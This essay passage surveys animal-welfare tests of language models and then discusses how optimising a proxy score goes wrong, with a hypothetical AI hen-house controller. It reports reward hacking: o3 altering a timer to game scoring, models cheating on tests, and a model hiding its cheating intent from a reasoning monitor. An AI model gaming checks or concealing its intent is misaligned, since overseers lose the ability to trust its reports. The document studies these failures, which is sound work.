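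CaML's companion test, *MORU*, covers humans, aliens and digital minds but not animals. Scores range from 67.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4 for GPT-5.2. According to Faunalytics, models rank similarly on the two tests, which the makers take as a sign that compassion is a single trait. But CaML's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models* lists GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judges for the animal leaderboard, and CaML used the same two for MORU. If these judges give higher scores to a certain style of answer, the same models will do well on both tests regardless of their compassion.

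### Pressure, bookings and tractors

Later tests make it harder for a model to score well with one good answer. For *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,088 five-turn conversations. Each begins with an everyday question, such as which anti-barking collar to buy. The user next asks directly about the animal's welfare, then pushes back for three turns with arguments such as cost or tradition. Another model rates the tested model from 0 to 1 on how well it keeps to its position.

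Among seven models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lowest at 0.31. Four models ranked differently on this measure than on raising animal welfare unprompted in the first turn. Models held their position best for pets, followed by wild animals, farmed animals and invertebrates.

Human experts checked 40 of the Claude conversations and scored them 0.27 lower on average than the AI judge did. Subtracting 0.27 would lower Claude's score to about 0.49, well below the 0.66 of the runner-up, GPT-5.5. But this check can't show whether Claude's lead is real, because a different judge graded GPT-5.5 and nobody checked that judge against humans in the same way. The experts also barely agreed with one another.

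Two other tests avoid AI judges by scoring actions. The first, from *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), has a model work as a travel agent for a user who never mentions animals. In each of 13 scenarios, the model books one of six to eight activities, and a simple program checks which. Booking at random would avoid animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with the lowest at 19 per cent.

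This doesn't mean the models prefer cruelty, since the researchers deliberately made the harmful activity the closest match to the request. A human travel agent might book it too, but nobody has yet tested humans on the same scenarios. When the instructions described the agency as a company that values animals, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

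In the second test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel. The instructions said that the crew's score included its morality, but not whether that covered animals. GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4 per cent of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini hit 98.8 per cent. Driving over a rock uses 10 units of fuel, and all nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

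The researchers then told two of the models more about the test:

| Share of animals driven over | Not told | Told it was an evaluation | Told that animals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Once the models were told that animals counted, the test barely distinguished between them, much as Strathern would have predicted. But if the animals had been real, nearly all of them would have survived. Telling a model that animals count is useful when it controls a real tractor, because the owner wants it to avoid them, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the model will treat animals that its instructions don't mention.

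When the instructions didn't mention morality, the six models that reason before answering ran over between 85 and 100 per cent of the animals. Even when the instructions did mention it, small changes to them affected the results. Removing four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, cut the share of animals Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over from 39 per cent to 4 per cent.

The tests also give conflicting results. Of the four models that took both the travel and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. In conversation, models defended wild animals more firmly than farmed ones, but all nine models in the tractor test ran over wild animals more often. They may have spared pigs and cows because these were the farmer's property. A company that trained its model to score well on one of these tests couldn't assume it would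 do well on the others.

### Whether training towards a score carries over

A developer of the second AnimalHarmBench commented that models score near 100 per cent if they see the marking criteria first. Faunalytics presents similar results as good news, because they suggest that models already know how to consider animals and only need prompting. The newsletter is more pessimistic, concluding that such tests partly measure how well models guess what the grader wants. Its author put the elephant question to a DeepSeek model, which began its written reasoning by calling it a common dilemma for tourists who want to make an ethical choice. The model could infer the expected answer from the question without suspecting a test, because people who compare treks with sanctuaries online are mostly animal advocates.

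As further evidence, the author compares models' scores on ANIMA with their scores on logic puzzles that require inferring what the puzzle-maker intended. The two are modestly correlated, but with only six models, this could easily be chance, so the elephant example is more convincing.

Training raises these scores too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent on ANIMA, and the other scored 40 per cent.

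The advantage didn't last through further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, after which the two copies scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers.

A model trained on documents about animals also scored higher on questions about compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. It did no worse on standard tests of safety and ability.

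But the score wasn't a true held-out measure, because the researchers developed the test alongside the training. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents and judged the answers. In one comparison, documents from Gemini produced a score of 46.7 per cent, while documents from Grok and Claude, made with the same instructions, produced 37.3 and 38.4. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's documents were better, but a Gemini judge may instead give higher scores to answers that resemble Gemini's own writing. Human graders could settle the question, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet compared their judge with human experts.

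The style of training text can matter as well as its content. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) changed one feature of the writing at a time in passages about animal welfare and trained a very small model on each version. Nine of the ten features significantly changed the model's score on a separate test.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides some evidence against AI companies' worry that a model trained this way would lecture everyone about animals. Researchers trained a model to take animal suffering seriously and tested it on 200 new prompts. It still answered coding and science questions normally, without bringing up animals.

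There is little evidence on whether better answers lead to better actions, which is what matters most for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested what their models wrote, but not what the models would do in tasks such as booking travel or driving a tractor. The travel study cites 2026 research in which training on synthetic documents carried over reliably to tasks with tools, but ordinary training on conversations did not. An obvious next step would be to run the document-trained model through the travel and tractor tests.

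### What happens when software pursues a proxy

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people score answers was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" model instead. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

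The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In the simplest method, the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes best. The gain in the gold score then follows the curve

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. For this method, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

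Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5. The gain peaks at 2 when *d* is 2, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 148 answers. It returns to zero when *d* is 4, or about 24 million answers, and searching further gives a worse result than picking an answer at random. Training the model by trial and error gives a curve with a different shape that also rises and then falls. With larger proxies and more data, more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell.

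"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" could identify the point at which further optimizing a proxy score began to lower the gold score, because it had a gold score to treat as the true measure. A farm has no gold score for how its hens feel. It is also unclear how far the paper's curves apply to barns, since they come from language models.

In 2025 experiments, more capable models exploited measures in ways that resemble tampering with a sensor. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, it was supposed to make a program faster but altered the timer instead. On another set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see how the first set was scored.

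Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 did so 76 per cent of the time in one version. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned during training to pass coding tests by making programs quit before the tests ran. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of these cheats, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It eventually stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat. Reading the reasoning had been a useful way to detect cheating until the researchers made it part of the reward.

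### A hen house that rewards fewer pecks

Suppose a company's software earns a reward whenever the cameras in a hen house detect fewer pecks between birds. It can order litter, dim the lights, choose the breed of the next flock, or adjust how certain the cameras' software must be before it counts a peck. These figures are invented:

| | Actual pecks per hour | Share detected | Detected pecks per hour | Cost |
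|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| Add litter | 50 | 90% | 45 | 10 |
| Choose quieter birds | 40 | 90% | 36 | 3 |
| Dim the lights | 60 | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| Count only near-certain pecks | 100 | 20% | 20 | 0 |

The software will change the counting rule, which does nothing for the hens. If the company forbids that, the software will dim the lights, which helps somewhat. Detected pecks fall by 60, but 24 of those still happen and the cameras miss them in the dark. Infrared cameras that detected 90 per cent of pecks at any brightness would count 54 in the dim house, and litter would then score better than dimming. Quieter birds would still score best, and the count can't show whether those hens mind their conditions less or only show it less.

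In 1999 Jørgen Kjaer and Klaus Vestergaard compared young hens under 3 lux, roughly candlelight, with others under 30 lux, and found that severe feather pecking was more common under the brighter light. So a farmer who dims the lights during an outbreak of pecking may save some birds from serious injury.

The light level hens prefer depends on their age and on what they are doing. Neville Prescott and Christopher Wathes found in 2002 that hens would rather eat under 200 lux than in near-darkness. In another experiment, two-week-old birds spent most of their time in the brightest area, but at six weeks they chose the dimmest for resting and perching. In 2016, American researchers let hens choose among five levels from under 1 to 100 lux, and during the lit hours the birds spent more time at 5 lux than at any brighter level. A good hen house would therefore have both bright and dim areas. A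 controller that dims the whole house prevents hens from choosing between them, and very dim light can also disturb the growth of young birds' eyes. EU law requires enough light for hens to see one another and explore their surroundings.

Dimming could also spoil the software's later training. Maier and colleagues discuss "performativity", in which a system changes the data it later learns from. If the company retrains its software on footage from dim houses, the software may classify a dark barn full of inactive hens as normal and flag an active flock as a problem.

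### Which safeguards carry over to software

A held-out measure can be used to check software as well as people. A person could examine the feathers and skin of randomly chosen hens every month and withhold the results from the controller. If the cameras counted three quarters fewer pecks but the hens kept losing feathers at the same rate, the company would know that the cameras were missing pecks.

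The company has to keep the measure out of its decisions about the controller as well as out of the reward. If engineers try 50 versions and keep the one whose hens have the best feathers, they are optimising for feathers, even though the feather score was not part of any version's reward. They then need another measure for the final check. Baker and colleagues' result is a warning about what happens when developers can't resist using their best monitor for training.

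Limits on what the software may do are easier to enforce than limits on a farm manager. The company could let the software add litter or pecking blocks freely, but set a minimum light level, require a person to approve any change of breed, and block access to the cameras and the counting rule. Of the changes in the example, only adding litter would remain unrestricted. These limits may also rule out good ideas nobody had thought of, so the software should be able to propose other changes for people to test.

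Tests of what animals choose can catch problems that feather condition doesn't show. The company could light half the house brightly and half dimly, and see where the hens forage and rest. It could also run the door-pushing test on the quieter birds to see whether they still want litter. The controller must not be able to influence the test, because it could make the hens seem to prefer the dim half by putting the feed there.

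Other safeguards work less well with AI systems. Threatening to end a supplier's contract improved stunning because managers cared about keeping the contract, but the same threat affects software only through the people who own it.

Drawing indicators at random for each inspection is also somewhat less effective with AI systems. Software rewarded after each draw can learn over many draws how to raise scores on the whole list, including by methods that don't help the animals. Withholding the results would prevent this, but then they couldn't serve as a reward.

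A flock of laying hens usually stays in the barn for more than a year, so a manager who tries one change per flock tests fewer than one a year. Software that runs 200 barns and tries one change a week in each runs 10,400 trials a year. If some change raises the welfare score without improving welfare, the software is much more likely to find it. Monthly feather checks might come too late to stop that change from spreading to every barn, so the company should try changes in a few barns first and wait for the held-out results before extending them.

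### The case for constant measurement

Cheap, continuous measurement could also make gaming harder. Much of the gaming on farms and in slaughterhouses, such as putting prods away when an auditor arrives, depends on inspectors seeing little. A camera that runs all day removes most opportunities for this. It also covers the whole flock, so a farm is less likely to pass or fail by luck. Automated scoring also avoids the pressure that angry owners can put on inspectors at horse shows.

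Once a hen house has cameras to count pecks, adding other measures costs little. The same system could also record how much the hens forage, dustbathe and rest. A scheme could reward one or two of these measures and keep the rest as checks. If the system reduced pecking by dimming the lights, a fall in foraging would show that something was wrong even as the peck count improved.

This is a strong argument against concealment by people if someone other than the farm controls the recordings. It is weaker against a controller that changes the animals or their surroundings, because cameras can accurately record a quiet barn all day without showing why it is quiet. Measures from the same cameras also share the same faults. If dim light hides pecks, it may hide dustbathing too. At least one check should come from a different source, such as a person who handles the birds or a slaughterhouse that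 records their injuries.
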